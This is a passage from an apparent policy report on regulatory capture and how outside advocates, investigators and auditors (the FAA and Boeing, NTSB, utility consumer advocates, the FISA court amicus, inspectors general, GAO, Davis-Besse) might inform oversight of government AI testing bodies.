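| Employees had little protection if they spoke up | Whistleblower protections, and an outside expert review of Boeing's safety culture |
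| Companies treated compliance as safety | Manufacturers must adopt a safety management system, a formal process for finding and reducing risks |
| Officials moved between the FAA and manufacturers | FAA supervisors may not oversee a manufacturer that recently employed them, and an existing two-year bar on representing airlines now covers manufacturers |
| Congress had pressed for speed | The law repealed two of the 2018 provisions on faster certification |

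The restriction on FAA supervisors applies to people arriving from industry, whom ordinary cooling-off rules do not cover. Most of the provisions concern the approval of new designs, and few affect how workers assemble aircraft already in production.

### What happened after the law

In August 2021, the FAA told Boeing that some members of its unit still described conflicts of interest and struggled to be open with the government (Stars and Stripes, 2021). The expert panel that the law required published its review in February 2024. According to AVweb's *Report Raps Boeing Internal Safety Oversight*, the panel found that Boeing had restructured the management of the unit, which then had about 1,000 members, but that members could still face retaliation.

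The FAA later penalized an actual case of pressure, which is stronger evidence than members' fears. In January 2026, Boeing paid a $3.1 million fine for a series of violations, including an employee's attempt to make a unit member approve an aircraft that did not meet standards. The payment had not been public (Ryan, 2026, *Boeing's $3.1 Million FAA Fine Payment Went Undisclosed*) until BNN Bloomberg's *Boeing paid US$3.1 million fine to FAA over widespread safety violations* (2026) revealed it in September. The fine was less than Boeing's average revenue per half hour in 2024. Boeing had already settled similar allegations for $1.21 million shortly after the law passed, according to Fierce Electronics' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight*. The law may have helped the FAA punish interference but did not end it.

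On January 5, 2024, a door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit, blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 as it climbed away from Portland, Oregon. Nobody died. Workers at Boeing's factory had removed the plug for a repair and put it back without its four bolts, and no record of the removal existed.

The FAA had stopped letting Boeing sign the final airworthiness certificate for new MAX aircraft in 2019. According to View from the Wing's *FAA Gives Boeing Back The Power To Declare New 737 MAX*, FAA inspectors had been signing for every new MAX since then, so one of them must have approved the Alaska aircraft. An inspector at the end of the line could not have seen that bolts were missing behind a cabin wall. Taking the final signature away from Boeing did not help because the mistake happened earlier, in a step that nobody had documented.

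After the accident, the FAA audited MAX production, and The New York Times reported that Boeing had failed 33 of 89 checks. Members of Congress had asked the inspector general to examine FAA oversight of Boeing's production as early as November 2021. The Department of Transportation OIG (2024) published the resulting audit in October 2024, and FLYING's *DOT Audit* described its verdict on that oversight as "not effective." View from the Wing reports that, according to the inspector general, FAA officials had tried in August 2023 to return final certificates to Boeing without any objective criteria. Problems with the 737 were increasing at the time, and the case for the 787 was based on three inspections.

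The FAA was more careful the second time it delegated airworthiness certification to Boeing. From September 29, 2025, Boeing and the FAA issued certificates for some 737 MAX and 787 aircraft in alternating weeks (FAA, 2025). On July 20, 2026, the agency returned all of this work on the two models to Boeing. The FAA (2026) reasoned that over eight months it had seen "comparable production quality findings" whoever issued the certificates, and that its inspectors could now spend more time on earlier stages of production.

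Alternation allows a comparison similar to the one Agarwal and colleagues made between state and federal bank examiners. The FAA's comparison is weaker evidence because its announcement contained no figures and Boeing knew which weeks the government would inspect. Similar results could mean that Boeing's inspectors were as strict as the FAA's, or that neither group finds much at the end of the production line. The door-plug accident supports the FAA's second reason, though, since an inspector watching the repair might have caught the error. The German trade site airliners.de reported in *US-Verkehrsministerium lässt FAA-Aufsicht über Boeing untersuchen* that the inspector general has since opened another audit of how the FAA oversees Boeing, other manufacturers and their suppliers.

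### The Southwest Airlines inspectors

A regulator that employs its own inspectors can still be captured if their supervisor stops them from acting. From 2003 onward, Bobby Boutris, an FAA inspector in Texas, asked to open a formal investigation into how Southwest Airlines tracked mandatory safety work. His supervisor, Douglas Gawadzinski, repeatedly refused.

In March 2007 Southwest disclosed that it had missed required checks for fuselage cracks on 46 of its older 737s. The rules required the airline to ground those aircraft until it had checked them. Gawadzinski let them keep flying, and they made 1,451 more flights in nine days. Southwest then found cracks in six of them. The airline's liaison with the FAA was a former inspector from the same FAA office. Boutris and a colleague, Douglas Peters, took the matter to Congress, which held a hearing in April 2008. The FAA had proposed a fine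 of $10.2 million, and Southwest settled for $7.5 million.

This case fits the definition of capture better than the MAX does, because the FAA's supervisor knew the facts and the rule was clear. The evidence about motive is weaker. Nobody showed that Gawadzinski expected a job at Southwest, and a long working relationship could also explain what he did.

The FAA responded in 2011 by barring airlines from using a former inspector to represent them before the agency if that person had overseen the airline in the previous two years. Congress put the rule into law in 2012. The rule applies to the airline, which could lose its certificate. It would have kept Southwest's liaison out of that role for a time, but it would not have changed Gawadzinski's power over Boutris's requests. Another part of the 2012 law addressed that problem by creating an office inside the FAA to investigate safety complaints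 from its employees. In 2008 the House had voted to make senior inspectors change airlines every five years, but the bill died in the Senate.

The FAA still did not supervise Southwest closely. In a later inquiry based on whistleblowers' accounts, Senate Commerce Committee staff found that the FAA had let the airline fly dozens of aircraft whose airworthiness was unknown.

### Investigators with no power to regulate

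The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates transport accidents, determines their probable cause and recommends changes. It cannot write safety rules, ground an aircraft or fine a company. The FAA must reply to the board's recommendations within 90 days but does not have to follow them. Congress separated the board from the Transportation Department in the 1970s so that it could judge the department's agencies, including the FAA. The board does not approve aircraft, so its members have no past approvals to defend and little reason to avoid criticizing the FAA.

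In June 2025 the National Transportation Safety Board blamed the door-plug accident on Boeing's inadequate training, guidance and oversight of factory workers, and named the FAA's ineffective oversight as a contributing factor. Like the FAA, the board relies on industry for information. Manufacturers take part in its investigations and supply experts, but they have no say in its conclusions. When the board asked Boeing for records of the work on the door plug, Boeing said it believed none existed.

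Indonesia and Ethiopia led the investigations of the MAX crashes, with the NTSB assisting. In 2019 the NTSB recommended that the FAA require manufacturers to account for how pilots respond to several alarms at once. A board like the NTSB can act only after something has gone wrong, but an accident gives it evidence that a company would find hard to keep secret.

The board's independence has become less secure. President Trump dismissed its vice chair, Alvin Brown, in May 2025. Because the board does not regulate anyone, it might qualify for the small exception that *Trump v. Slaughter* left for bodies without executive power. However, it decides pilots' appeals against FAA penalties, which a court might consider an exercise of executive power.

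### Whether an agency can know enough

Defenders of delegation argue that no agency can match the manufacturer's knowledge. View from the Wing compares roughly 400 FAA certification engineers with 40,000 to 45,000 engineers at Boeing and concludes that the company should do the certifying. The safety record supports them, as the Joint Authorities Technical Review counted only one US airline passenger death in more than ten years of heavy FAA delegation.

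Even a few FAA engineers who knew that one sensor could trigger MCAS, and how far it could move the stabilizer, would have had reason to object. The agency also needs its own experts to decide which work to keep in-house, because a company's employees cannot make that decision impartially. The panel concluded that a shortage of FAA staff might have contributed to the failure, and that some engineers had limited experience of key parts of the aircraft. It recommended that the FAA have enough experienced engineers that it would never have to delegate a decision for lack of staff.

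This evidence comes from one failure, and there is no similar agency with more engineers to compare it with. It agrees with Agarwal and colleagues' finding that the training and experience of state bank examiners mattered more than their number. Expertise also went to waste in the MAX case because the flight-test staff knew about the new MCAS but the certification engineers did not, and because managers could overrule specialists who had the facts.

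Like Boeing, AI developers run most of the tests on their own products, but in the United States and Britain they do not need government approval before releasing a model. A developer can also change a model after a government test, as Boeing changed MCAS after preparing the first safety documents. Requiring developers to report any large increase in a model's abilities after testing would address this, provided that the government had experts who could interpret the reports. Licensed verifiers could increase the number of testers, but an agency would need its own experts to judge their work.

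AI testers have an advantage over aircraft inspectors because they can learn a good deal by running a model without knowing how the developer built it. But they need the developer's consent, whereas Boeing could not sell the MAX without the FAA's certificate.

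## Public advocates who argue against industry before regulators

A regulator with its own experts may still hear only one side of an argument. When an electric utility asks a state commission for higher rates, it sends lawyers, accountants and engineers, and it knows more about its costs than anyone else. A household that stands to lose a few dollars a month has no reason to hire its own experts. Schwarcz (2014), in *Preventing Capture Through Consumer Empowerment Programs*, calls this a collective action problem. A commission that rules on the evidence in front of it will therefore tend to favor the company.

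Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite set out the theory behind public advocates in their 1992 book *Responsive Regulation*. They argue that a regulator and a firm both gain from cooperating, because the firm fixes problems without a lawsuit and the regulator spends less on enforcement. But years of cooperation between the same people also make capture easier. They propose adding a public interest group that sees everything the regulator sees, sits in on the negotiations and can sue the firm if the regulator will not. The firm would then have to win over both the regulator and the group, and the group could expose a regulator that ignored a violation.

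### How a utility advocate works

American states have tried something close to this for half a century. Rising fuel costs pushed up electricity bills in the 1970s, and many people suspected that the utility commissions were serving the companies. According to NCEP's *Public Utilities Commissions and Consumer Advocates*, a guide from a council of state electricity officials, legislatures created consumer advocates because individual customers could not realistically take part in the commissions' complex cases. Fremeth, Holburn and Spiller (2013), in *The impact of consumer advocates on regulatory policy*, count 33 states that have created one by law.

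The typical office had 10 to 15 staff and a budget of $1 million to $2 million in 2009. Depending on the state, the money comes from the state budget or from a fee on utility bills, according to NCEP. The governor appoints the advocate in 15 states, the attorney general in seven, and a legislative committee or another body in the rest.

An advocate may take part in any rate case. Before these offices existed, a commission could refuse to admit a consumer group, and a group that spent money arguing for admission had less left for the case. The advocate also receives everything the utility files with the commission, can call its own witnesses, and can appeal the decision to a state court. Commissions must base their decisions on the evidence and give reasons, so a court can overturn a decision that dismisses an advocate's testimony without explanation.

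In a 2006 Illinois case, Commonwealth Edison asked for $337 million more a year and an 11 percent return on equity, the profit allowed on shareholders' investment. The state's Citizens Utility Board hired an expert who used a different valuation method and argued for a much lower return. The commission did not accept the expert's figure, but it set the return at 10.045 percent, below the 10.19 percent its own staff recommended.

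### Whether advocates change decisions

To find out whether this happens generally, Fremeth and colleagues analyzed 1,349 major rate reviews of 186 electric utilities between 1980 and 2007. Their method relies on states that gained an advocate during those years and accounts for interest rates, fuel prices, party control and the size of the commission's staff. Utilities usually choose when to ask for higher rates and may wait if they expect a hostile hearing. The researchers therefore estimated each utility's chance of having a review in a given year and used it to correct their comparison of returns.

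The average utility had a review every 3.6 years. Utilities in states with an advocate were 14 percentage points less likely to have one in any given year. The returns that commissions set averaged 13.5 percent and were 0.45 percentage points lower in states with an advocate. For the average utility in 2007, that meant $7.9 million less operating income a year, four to eight times the budget of a typical advocate's office. The money is a transfer from shareholders to customers, not a gain to the economy, and each household would have saved only about $6 a year.

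Households gained more from a shift in costs toward businesses. Residential customers normally paid 1.38 times as much per unit as other customers, and advocates reduced that ratio by 0.12, which saved a household about $42 a year. But this estimate depends on only three states that created advocates between 1990 and 2007, so it is much less certain.

The estimate for returns has a similar weakness. Sixteen states created their advocates after 1980, 12 of them between 1981 and 1984, so for most of these states the period before the advocate lasted only a few years, when interest rates were near their peak. The fall in the number of reviews is also hard to interpret. Skipping a review spares customers an increase when costs are rising, but interest rates fell for much of the later period, and a utility that avoided a review could keep a return that the commission had set when borrowing was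 more expensive.

### Why legislatures created them

States did not adopt advocates at random, which makes it harder to claim that the advocates caused lower returns. Holburn and Vanden Bergh (2006), in *Consumer capture of regulatory institutions*, studied 46 states from 1970 to 1995, and 31 of them created an advocate. A state with otherwise average conditions had about a 2.6 percent chance of creating one in a given year. The chance was about four times higher when Democrats held the governorship and both legislative chambers.

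Holburn and Vanden Bergh also scored each government's prospects of staying in power by its party's recent record in office. The estimated chance of creating an advocate was 20 percent for Democratic governments with the weakest prospects and below 1 percent for those with the strongest. They conclude that insecure governments wanted to lock in consumer-friendly regulation before their opponents took over. The pattern was strongest for offices that represented households and small businesses but not industrial users.

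A government that wants lower rates can also appoint commissioners who agree, so returns might have fallen even without an advocate. Fremeth and colleagues allow for the governing party and the share of Democrats on the commission, but not for every change in public anger about bills. To address this, they predicted whether a state would have an advocate from whether it had an ombudsman, an official who handles complaints about government and plays no part in rate cases. The estimated cut in returns rose to 0.83 points. However, they chose ombudsmen because states that have them plausibly have stronger pro-consumer feeling, which could also affect the commissioners directly, so the check does little to settle the question. Advocates probably lower returns, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

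The same history suggests that an advocate can resist capture by a faction. Fremeth and colleagues knew of no state that had abolished its advocate, although parties that had not wanted these offices must often have won power since. A legislature can still underfund an office or appoint a timid advocate, and neither would show up in a count of surviving offices.

### Settlements in Florida

Advocates also negotiate with utilities, and the best-documented results are from Florida. *Stipulations, the Consumer Advocate and Utility Regulation in Florida* (Littlechild 2006) covers 233 cases from 1976 to 2002 that affected the revenue of telephone, electricity and gas companies. Florida's advocate, the Office of Public Counsel, had about 15 staff and $2.5 million a year, roughly a tenth of the commission's budget. A legislative committee appoints the Public Counsel for one year at a time, but Jack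 Shreve held the post for more than 25 years.

| Type of case | Settled with the Public Counsel | Other cases |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews of whether a company earned too much | 29 cases, average cut of $49.6 million | 64 cases, average cut of $6.7 million |
| Company requests for higher rates | 6 cases, 34.7 percent of the request allowed on average | 76 cases, 52.2 percent allowed on average |

The 29 settlements accounted for 77 percent of the value of all cuts that followed earnings reviews. Littlechild leaves open how much the settlements contributed to the cuts. The Public Counsel could choose which cases to settle, and had good reason to agree to large cuts and avoid increases. The commission could also impose large cuts without a settlement. In 1988, after talks with the telephone company Southern Bell failed, it ordered a permanent cut of $227 million a year and a one-time cut of $249.4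 million.

Settlements reduce openness because the parties negotiate in private and the public never learns what the advocate gave up. The commission almost always approved the settlements. Littlechild found only one that it rejected, and it approved that one after the parties revised it.

### When the advocate is captured or bypassed

Ayres and Braithwaite recognized that a firm might capture the third party as well, and proposed that public interest groups compete for the role so that a complacent group could lose it. The advocate might also speak for the best organized customers, who are usually large businesses. Holburn and Vanden Bergh found some support for this concern, since states where industry used more electricity were much more likely to create an office that represented industrial users along with everyone else. But leaving consumers to organize themselves may be worse. In Ontario,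 large industrial and commercial customers dominated consumer representation before the province's energy regulator, according to Ivey Business School's *Consumer Advocacy in Ontario's Energy Sector* (2016).

Florida has recently had both kinds of trouble. In 2021 the Public Counsel joined retailers and industrial users in a settlement with Florida Power & Light that raised rates by $692 million in 2022 and $560 million in 2023. Other groups thought the deal was bad for customers and sued. In 2023 the Florida Supreme Court found that the commission had not properly justified its approval, according to Florida Public Power's *Justices Reject Challenge to FPL Settlement*. The court then rejected a second challenge in *Florida Rising, Inc., et al. vs. Florida Public Service Commission* (2025). Opposition from other consumer groups does not prove that the advocate was captured, because any compromise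 will disappoint somebody.

In August 2025, Florida Power & Light reached its next settlement with large industrial and commercial customers but without the Public Counsel, who joined consumer groups in proposing a rival deal. The commission's chairman dismissed that proposal, according to WUWF's *'Counter proposal' nixed in FPL rate case* (2025). After nine days of hearings with 52 witnesses, the commission unanimously approved the company's settlement on November 20, according to the Florida Public Service Commission's *Order No. PSC-2026-0117-FOF-EI* (2026). The settlement lets the utility collect an additional $6.9 billion over four years, according to E&E News' *PSC unanimously approves Florida Power & Light rate hike settlement*.

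The Public Counsel appealed to the state's highest court in February 2026, Legal Newsline reported, and the commission refused in April to reconsider. The advocate stayed independent, but the company found other customers to sign the settlement. Requiring the advocate's consent to any settlement would prevent this, though it would also give one official a veto.

### A weaker version in insurance

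The evidence in Schwarcz's chapter comes from insurance, where consumers have had a much weaker form of representation. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners, through which state regulators coordinate their rules, picks people from consumer groups to take part in its proceedings. According to ThinkAdvisor (2015), it pays the expenses of those who need help and lets others decline the money to stay independent.

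In 2009 the budget for this was $120,000, which Birny Birnbaum, one of the representatives, said was less than the salary of a single industry lobbyist (PropertyCasualty360, 2009). Birnbaum also counted more than a thousand industry representatives at the association, many of them former insurance regulators. Most consumer representatives were volunteers, and Schwarcz, who was one himself, said they could do little between meetings because they had other jobs. Both wanted more money, but their complaints reflect a real difference from utility cases. Covering expenses can get a consumer representative to a meeting, but it does not pay for an expert to examine an insurer's figures. The association's model rules are also not binding until a state adopts them, so representatives have no ruling to appeal.

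### Advocates in secret proceedings

Some regulators cannot hold open hearings. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which approves US surveillance for intelligence purposes, works in secret and normally hears only from the government, without the target's knowledge. Since 2015, its judges have been able to appoint an outsider as *amicus curiae*, a "friend of the court," to present other arguments.

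The law requires the court to appoint an amicus when an application raises a new or significant question of law, unless the court finds an appointment inappropriate. A 2024 law extended this requirement to the court's reviews of the large surveillance programs that target foreigners abroad. The judges may also appoint an amicus in any other case. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts reported that in 2024 the surveillance courts made seven appointments, of five people, while the court received 352 applications. Amici took part in at most about 2 percent of cases.

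That rate alone doesn't show that the system is failing, because many applications raise no new legal question. The judges also modified or partly denied about 24 percent of applications in 2024, almost always without an amicus, though they denied none in full. The courts reported no case in which they had found an amicus inappropriate, but that offers limited reassurance because the judges themselves decide whether a question is new enough to call for one.

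The amici also see only the material that the court considers relevant, and they can't appeal on their own. Ten people are eligible, six lawyers and four technologists, and two of them have been eligible only since February 2026, according to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *Individuals Designated as Eligible to Serve as an Amicus Curiae*. David Kris, one of the lawyers, once ran the Justice Department's National Security Division, which brings the government's cases to the court. Such experience helps an amicus understand the programs, but an amicus who has it may also share the government's outlook.

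| | Utility advocate | Insurance representative | Surveillance court amicus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the person | Usually the governor, the attorney general or legislators | The regulators' association | The court |
| When the person takes part | In any rate case | At the association's meetings | When judges ask |
| Access to evidence | Everything the utility files | No general right to insurers' data | What the court considers relevant |
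| Right to appeal | Yes | No ruling to appeal | No |

The amici are the closest model for AI evaluations that a government withholds on security grounds, such as those the US center stopped publishing in June 2026. They show that a government can let outsiders, including technical experts, see secrets in order to argue against it. A law could assign a cleared advocate to every withheld evaluation so that officials would not decide when they needed an opponent. The advocate could read the full report and ask a judge to order the release of a summary.

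### What an AI advocate would need

A public advocate on AI would first need a proceeding to take part in. Neither the US center nor AISI rules on applications from developers, and no law makes them answer an objection. Fremeth and colleagues warn that consumer advocates may have less influence in Britain than in America because British regulators have weaker duties to respond to evidence. If a body has no such duty, an advocate can do little more than lobby it. H.R. 9363 would not change this for the US center. The regulator that the British MPs proposed would be a better setting, because an advocate could argue against a developer when the regulator decided whether to block a model.

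The European Union's AI Act gives outsiders a formal role. A scientific panel of independent experts can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" about a model it suspects of posing a serious risk, and an advisory forum includes both civil society groups and companies. But the Commission chooses the members of both bodies, and the AI Office does not have to act on an alert. The panel also advises the office rather than arguing against developers.

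A public advocate can cost little compared with the body it appears before. In Florida the ratio is about one to ten. H.R. 9363 would authorize $20 million a year for the US center, so the same ratio would give an advocate about $2 million a year, though AI experts cost more than most utility experts.

Deciding whom the advocate represents would be harder. Most electricity customers want lower bills, but people disagree about the main purpose of AI oversight, so whoever appointed the advocate would strongly influence which view it argued. A legislature could reduce the problem by giving the advocate a narrow task, such as challenging developers' safety claims or arguing for the publication of test results.

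## Inspectors general and legislative auditors

A public advocate can influence a regulator's decision only while it is still open. Inspectors general and legislative auditors usually get involved afterward, but they can read the regulator's own files. An inspector general works inside a government agency and reports to its head and to Congress. A legislative auditor, such as the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), works for lawmakers.

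### What auditors can and cannot do

The Inspector General Act of 1978 gives an inspector general access to an agency's records and the power to subpoena documents from companies. The office also interviews employees, runs a hotline for complaints, refers suspected crimes to prosecutors and publishes most of its audits. At most departments, the secretary has general supervision over the inspector general but may not stop an audit. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) can demand records from nearly any federal agency, and usually starts work because a congressional committee asks or a law requires it.

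Inspectors general and legislative auditors cannot change a regulator's decisions. If an audit shows that a regulator should have closed a bank or grounded an aircraft, the auditor can only recommend that it act differently, and the regulator may refuse. This keeps auditors independent, since an office that made those decisions would later have to audit its own work.

Auditors also struggle when people will not cooperate. Most inspectors general cannot force a former official to testify. The Commerce Department's inspector general abandoned one investigation of a senior official in fiscal 2025 "due to lack of cooperation," according to the office's budget request, *FY 2027 Congressional Submission* (2026). GAO can sue for records, but its best-known attempt, a 2002 case over Vice President Dick Cheney's energy task force, failed.

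The White House Office of Management and Budget has tested that weakness. In June 2026 Senator Gary Peters, a Democrat, said the budget office was refusing to cooperate with at least 14 GAO audits, at least ten of them required by law. Federal News Network's *Trump administration faces bipartisan pushback as lawmakers vet a slew of nominees* (2026) reported that Hal Duncan, the nominee for the office's deputy director, replied that GAO had seven times as many employees as the budget office and had 50 inquiries open with it in mid-2025. Senator Joni Ernst, a Republican, also complained that the budget office was slow to respond.

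### The hole in the Davis-Besse reactor

In 2001 inspectors at an American nuclear plant found cracks in the metal tubes that pass through the lid of the reactor vessel, the steel container that holds the fuel and cooling water. That August the Nuclear Regulatory Commission asked the owners of similar reactors to inspect their tubes by December 31 or explain why it was safe to wait. FirstEnergy would have had to shut down its Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio for the inspection, and wanted to wait for a refueling shutdown at the end of March 2002. The company argued that stopping early could be costly and cause power shortages in Ohio, according to CBS News' *Feds Let Suspect Nuke Plant Run*.

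The commission's staff drafted a shutdown order and sent it to the commissioners on November 21. Eight days later the head of reactor regulation accepted a compromise that let Davis-Besse run until February 16 with some extra precautions.

On March 7, 2002, during a shutdown, FirstEnergy found a pineapple-sized hole in the reactor's lid. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004) explains that acid in the leaking cooling water had eaten through the six-inch carbon steel, probably over several years. Only a stainless steel lining less than a third of an inch thick held back the water, and it had bulged and begun to crack. If the lining had burst and the backup systems had failed, the core would probably have melted.

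### What the inspector general found, and the commission's reply

On December 30, 2002, Hubert Bell, the commission's inspector general, reported on the delayed shutdown. He concluded that the decision "was driven in large part by a desire to lessen the financial impact" on the owner. He also found that the staff seemed to expect absolute proof of danger before closing a plant, although the legal standard was reasonable assurance of safety. The office that made the decision had not fully understood the extra precautions and had not documented its reasoning.

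The commission's chairman, Meserve (2003), wrote for all the commissioners in *Report on NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse* that four of the five findings were "unjustified, unfair, and misleading" and that the fifth was only partly correct. Meserve made three main arguments.

- The expert staff had agreed unanimously that running until February posed no significant safety concern, so cost never outweighed safety.
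- The December deadline had always allowed an owner to justify a later date.
- The cracks that inspectors later found in the tubes were within the range the staff had predicted. Nobody had known about the hole, so it was unfair to judge the decision by it.

The third argument has some merit, because the staff were deciding about cracked tubes. But according to GAO, the commission's inspectors knew of acid deposits on the lid and of air monitors clogged with the same acid, and did not recognize them as signs of the larger problem. The commission had also rated FirstEnergy a "good performer," which led to fewer inspections.

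GAO's report, published in May 2004, also weakened the first argument. GAO hired three engineering professors to check the risk estimate behind the decision. They found that the estimate understated the risk but still exceeded the level the commission generally accepted. The commission had no guidance for deciding when to shut a plant, so its staff used guidance meant for license changes. They took more than a year to publish a rationale. GAO concluded that with so little documentation it could not judge whether the decision was reasonable.

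GAO did not settle whether concern for the owner's costs had caused the delay. Bell and Meserve disagreed about motive, which was harder to determine from the files than the arithmetic. Bell also noted that considering the owner's costs fit the commission's own performance goal of reducing "unnecessary regulatory burden." The case for capture is incomplete under Carpenter and Moss's test because, although the policy openly favored owners, the record doesn't show that the industry had brought it about.

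In 2006 FirstEnergy admitted that employees had knowingly given the commission false information in the fall of 2001, and it agreed to pay $28 million. GAO's review was the fullest public account of the commission's decision, but it did not cover the deception behind that decision because the Justice Department was still investigating the company's conduct.

### What the regulator changed

The commission had already ordered its own review, whose lessons came out in September 2002. Its staff were also less hostile to Bell's second report, from October 2003, which covered how they had missed the corrosion during a refueling shutdown in 2000. Bell (2004) reports in *Agency Response to the Office of Inspector General (OIG) Event Inquiry* that the staff's reply acknowledged an "institutional failure" by the commission.

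GAO made five recommendations. In its comments on the draft, NRC (2004) complained that GAO's account was unbalanced and rejected two of the recommendations, which called for better ways to spot safety problems early and specific guidance on when to shut a plant down. NRC later carried out both. It issued the shutdown guidance for trial use in September 2005 and in final form that December. In July 2006 it added safety culture, meaning how seriously a plant's managers and workers treat safety, to its routine oversight. GAO now lists all five recommendations as implemented.

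This is fairly good evidence that an auditor can change a regulator's procedures without having power over it. The near miss itself, the commission's own review and pressure from Congress also contributed. But the commission had rejected these two measures after the near miss and after its own review, so GAO's persistence probably made a difference. "Implemented" means only that the guidance exists, not that the commission has since closed a plant it would otherwise have left running.

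### How much audits achieve

Agencies carry out roughly three quarters of GAO's recommendations within four years, according to GAO's yearly performance reports. This figure makes auditors look somewhat more effective than they are, because GAO itself decides when a recommendation counts as implemented, an easy recommendation counts as much as a hard one, and auditors may avoid proposing what an agency is sure to refuse. The Commerce Department's inspector general made 104 recommendations in 27 reports in fiscal 2025, according to Commerce OIG, mostly on matters such as grants, satellites and computer security.

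The best studies of whether audits change behavior concern theft of public money, where researchers can measure what went missing. In *Monitoring Corruption* (2007), Benjamin Olken studied about 600 village road projects in Indonesia and found that raising the chance of a government audit from 4 percent to certainty reduced missing spending by about eight percentage points. In *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?* (2018), Avis, Ferraz and Finan used the lotteries that selected Brazilian towns for audit and found that a past audit reduced later corruption by about 8 percent. Both effects were modest and depended on people expecting an auditor to find something. A regulator's leniency toward a company leaves no missing money to count, so audits may deter it less.

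Audits also come late. Bell reported 13 months after the Davis-Besse decision and GAO 30 months after, and the shutdown guidance took four years. If FirstEnergy had found only the cracks it expected, there would probably have been no audit.

Much of what the public knows about suspected capture comes from auditors. Inspectors general obtained the emails in which Washington Mutual's supervisors put off acting against the bank, and an inspector general established which FAA engineers knew about the new version of MCAS, the Boeing 737 MAX flight-control software. In the case of the Davis-Besse nuclear plant, the most revealing document was a shutdown order that the regulator drafted but never sent. Companies and regulators have no reason to publish this kind of evidence, and journalists cannot demand it.

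### The dismissals of January 2025

On January 24, 2025, four days into his second term, President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general by email, citing changing priorities. He did not give Congress the 30 days' notice or the detailed, case-specific reasons that a 2022 law required for each dismissal.

Eight of the dismissed inspectors general sued. In September 2025, federal judge Ana Reyes ruled that the dismissals broke the law but refused to reinstate anyone, because the president could give proper notice and dismiss them again a month later. The statute gives inspectors general little protection, as it requires a president to explain a dismissal but allows any explanation. A rule that let a president remove them only for misconduct would be stronger, but it would be hard to defend after *Trump v. Slaughter*, since inspectors general work inside executive departments and many have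 law enforcement powers.

The president also chooses the replacements, and by law must select them for integrity and ability, without regard to party. In a single week late in 2026, Senate committees took up nominees for six inspector general posts, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Six Watchdogs Get Walked Through the Senate Before the Landlord Changes* (2026). One of the nominees had co-written a chapter of Project 2025, a conservative plan for remaking the government. Democrats take control of the Senate in January 2027. The NASA nominee cleared committee on November 18 with no Democrats present, although the committee's rules called for some, according to *NASA and FCC Nominations Advance Out of Committee Despite Democratic Boycott* (2026). An inspector general who shares the president's aims is less likely to look for capture by a faction, though a nominee's politics do not prove that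 the audits will be lenient.

GAO is better protected because its head, the comptroller general, serves a single 15-year term and can be removed only by Congress. But the last term ended in December 2025, and the president nominates the successor. The Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Nominations* (2026) records a November 2026 hearing on the nominee, Eric Ueland. In 2025 Ueland became a deputy director of the White House budget office, which Peters accused of obstructing GAO. The long term would also protect a compliant comptroller general.

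### The office that covers the US center

The Commerce Department's inspector general has authority over every program in the department, including the US center. The office had no confirmed inspector general for the president to dismiss in January 2025. An acting inspector general was already running it in October 2024, according to a memorandum in Commerce OIG's *Top Management and Performance Challenges Facing the Department of Commerce* (2024).

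By September 2025 Duane Townsend was signing reports as "Performing the Duties of Inspector General," but on December 1 he signed one as acting inspector general. GAO ruled in *Violation of the Time Limit Imposed by the Federal Vacancies Reform Act*, a letter to the president of September 17, 2026, that this use of the title was illegal because the time limit on acting service had passed. The limit can be up to 300 days after an inauguration, which would have been mid-November 2025. Nobody was using the title by the time of GAO's letter. The violation was technical, but the vacancy behind it had lasted almost two years. An inspector general without Senate confirmation has less standing in a dispute with a secretary and may also be hoping for the permanent job.

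For fiscal 2027 the administration also asked Congress to cut the office's main appropriation from $48 million to $38 million and its positions from 175 to 143. Audit posts would fall from 112 to 92. The office said it would then use its staff "only for statutorily mandated functions" and the top priorities among the department's riskiest activities.

The center is an unlikely audit target because auditors choose targets partly by how much money is at risk, and its $10 million is about a tenth of one percent of the department's budget. Commerce OIG's *Office of Audit and Evaluation FY 2026 Work Plan* (2026), published in March, listed 23 projects, none of which concerned the center. Two concerned NIST's grant and subsidy programs, and one concerned controls on exports of advanced computing to the Gulf.

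### Who can audit AI testing bodies

| Auditor | AI body it covers | Who can remove its head | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce Department's inspector general | US center | The president, after notice to Congress | Cannot audit the White House |
| GAO | US center and the other agencies that test AI | Congress | Agencies can stall on records |
| UK National Audit Office | AISI | The monarch, at the request of both Houses of Parliament | May not question the merits of government policy |
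| European Court of Auditors | EU AI Office | The EU's Court of Justice | Mandate centers on how the EU manages its money |

Britain's National Audit Office reports to the Commons' Public Accounts Committee, which questions officials on its findings, and the government must then reply. Other select committees can also investigate AISI. *Guardrails for growth*, written by MPs, examined AISI's powers, but a select committee takes evidence from witnesses and has no auditors to go through an agency's files.

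There appears to be no published audit of the US center, AISI or the EU AI Office as of early December 2026. Auditors have mostly examined governments as users and buyers of AI. In May the Agriculture Department's inspector general found that 73 of the department's 82 AI uses lacked security authorization (Jamison, 2026, *OIG Finds Cybersecurity, Governance Gaps in USDA AI Systems*). GAO reviewed how four agencies buy AI. In 2024, Britain's National Audit Office reported on the government's use of AI, and the European Court of Auditors reported on the EU's investment in it. The AI section of Commerce OIG's *Top Management and Performance Challenges Facing the Department of Commerce* (2025) is also about the department's own use of AI.

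The closest precedent is an audit of another technical program at NIST, the center's parent agency. NIST maintains a public database of software vulnerabilities and had said it would clear a backlog by September 2024. The inspector general found that NIST never had a realistic plan to do so, and that the backlog grew from about 13,000 entries in June 2024 to more than 27,000 by the end of 2025 (Smith 2026, *Commerce OIG Calls for Changes to NIST Vulnerability Database Management*). The audit shows that the office can check a technical agency's public claims against its internal records.

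The same method would suit the center. Auditors could list every evaluation since June 2026, compare drafts with final versions, and find out who ordered each delay. Those with clearances could read the classified parts, and a public summary could state how many evaluations were withheld and why without describing any attack. An auditor can demand the files, whereas the members of Congress who asked about the halt in August could only request answers. Any committee's senior minority member can ask GAO for such a review, so Khanna would not have to wait for the majority to change.

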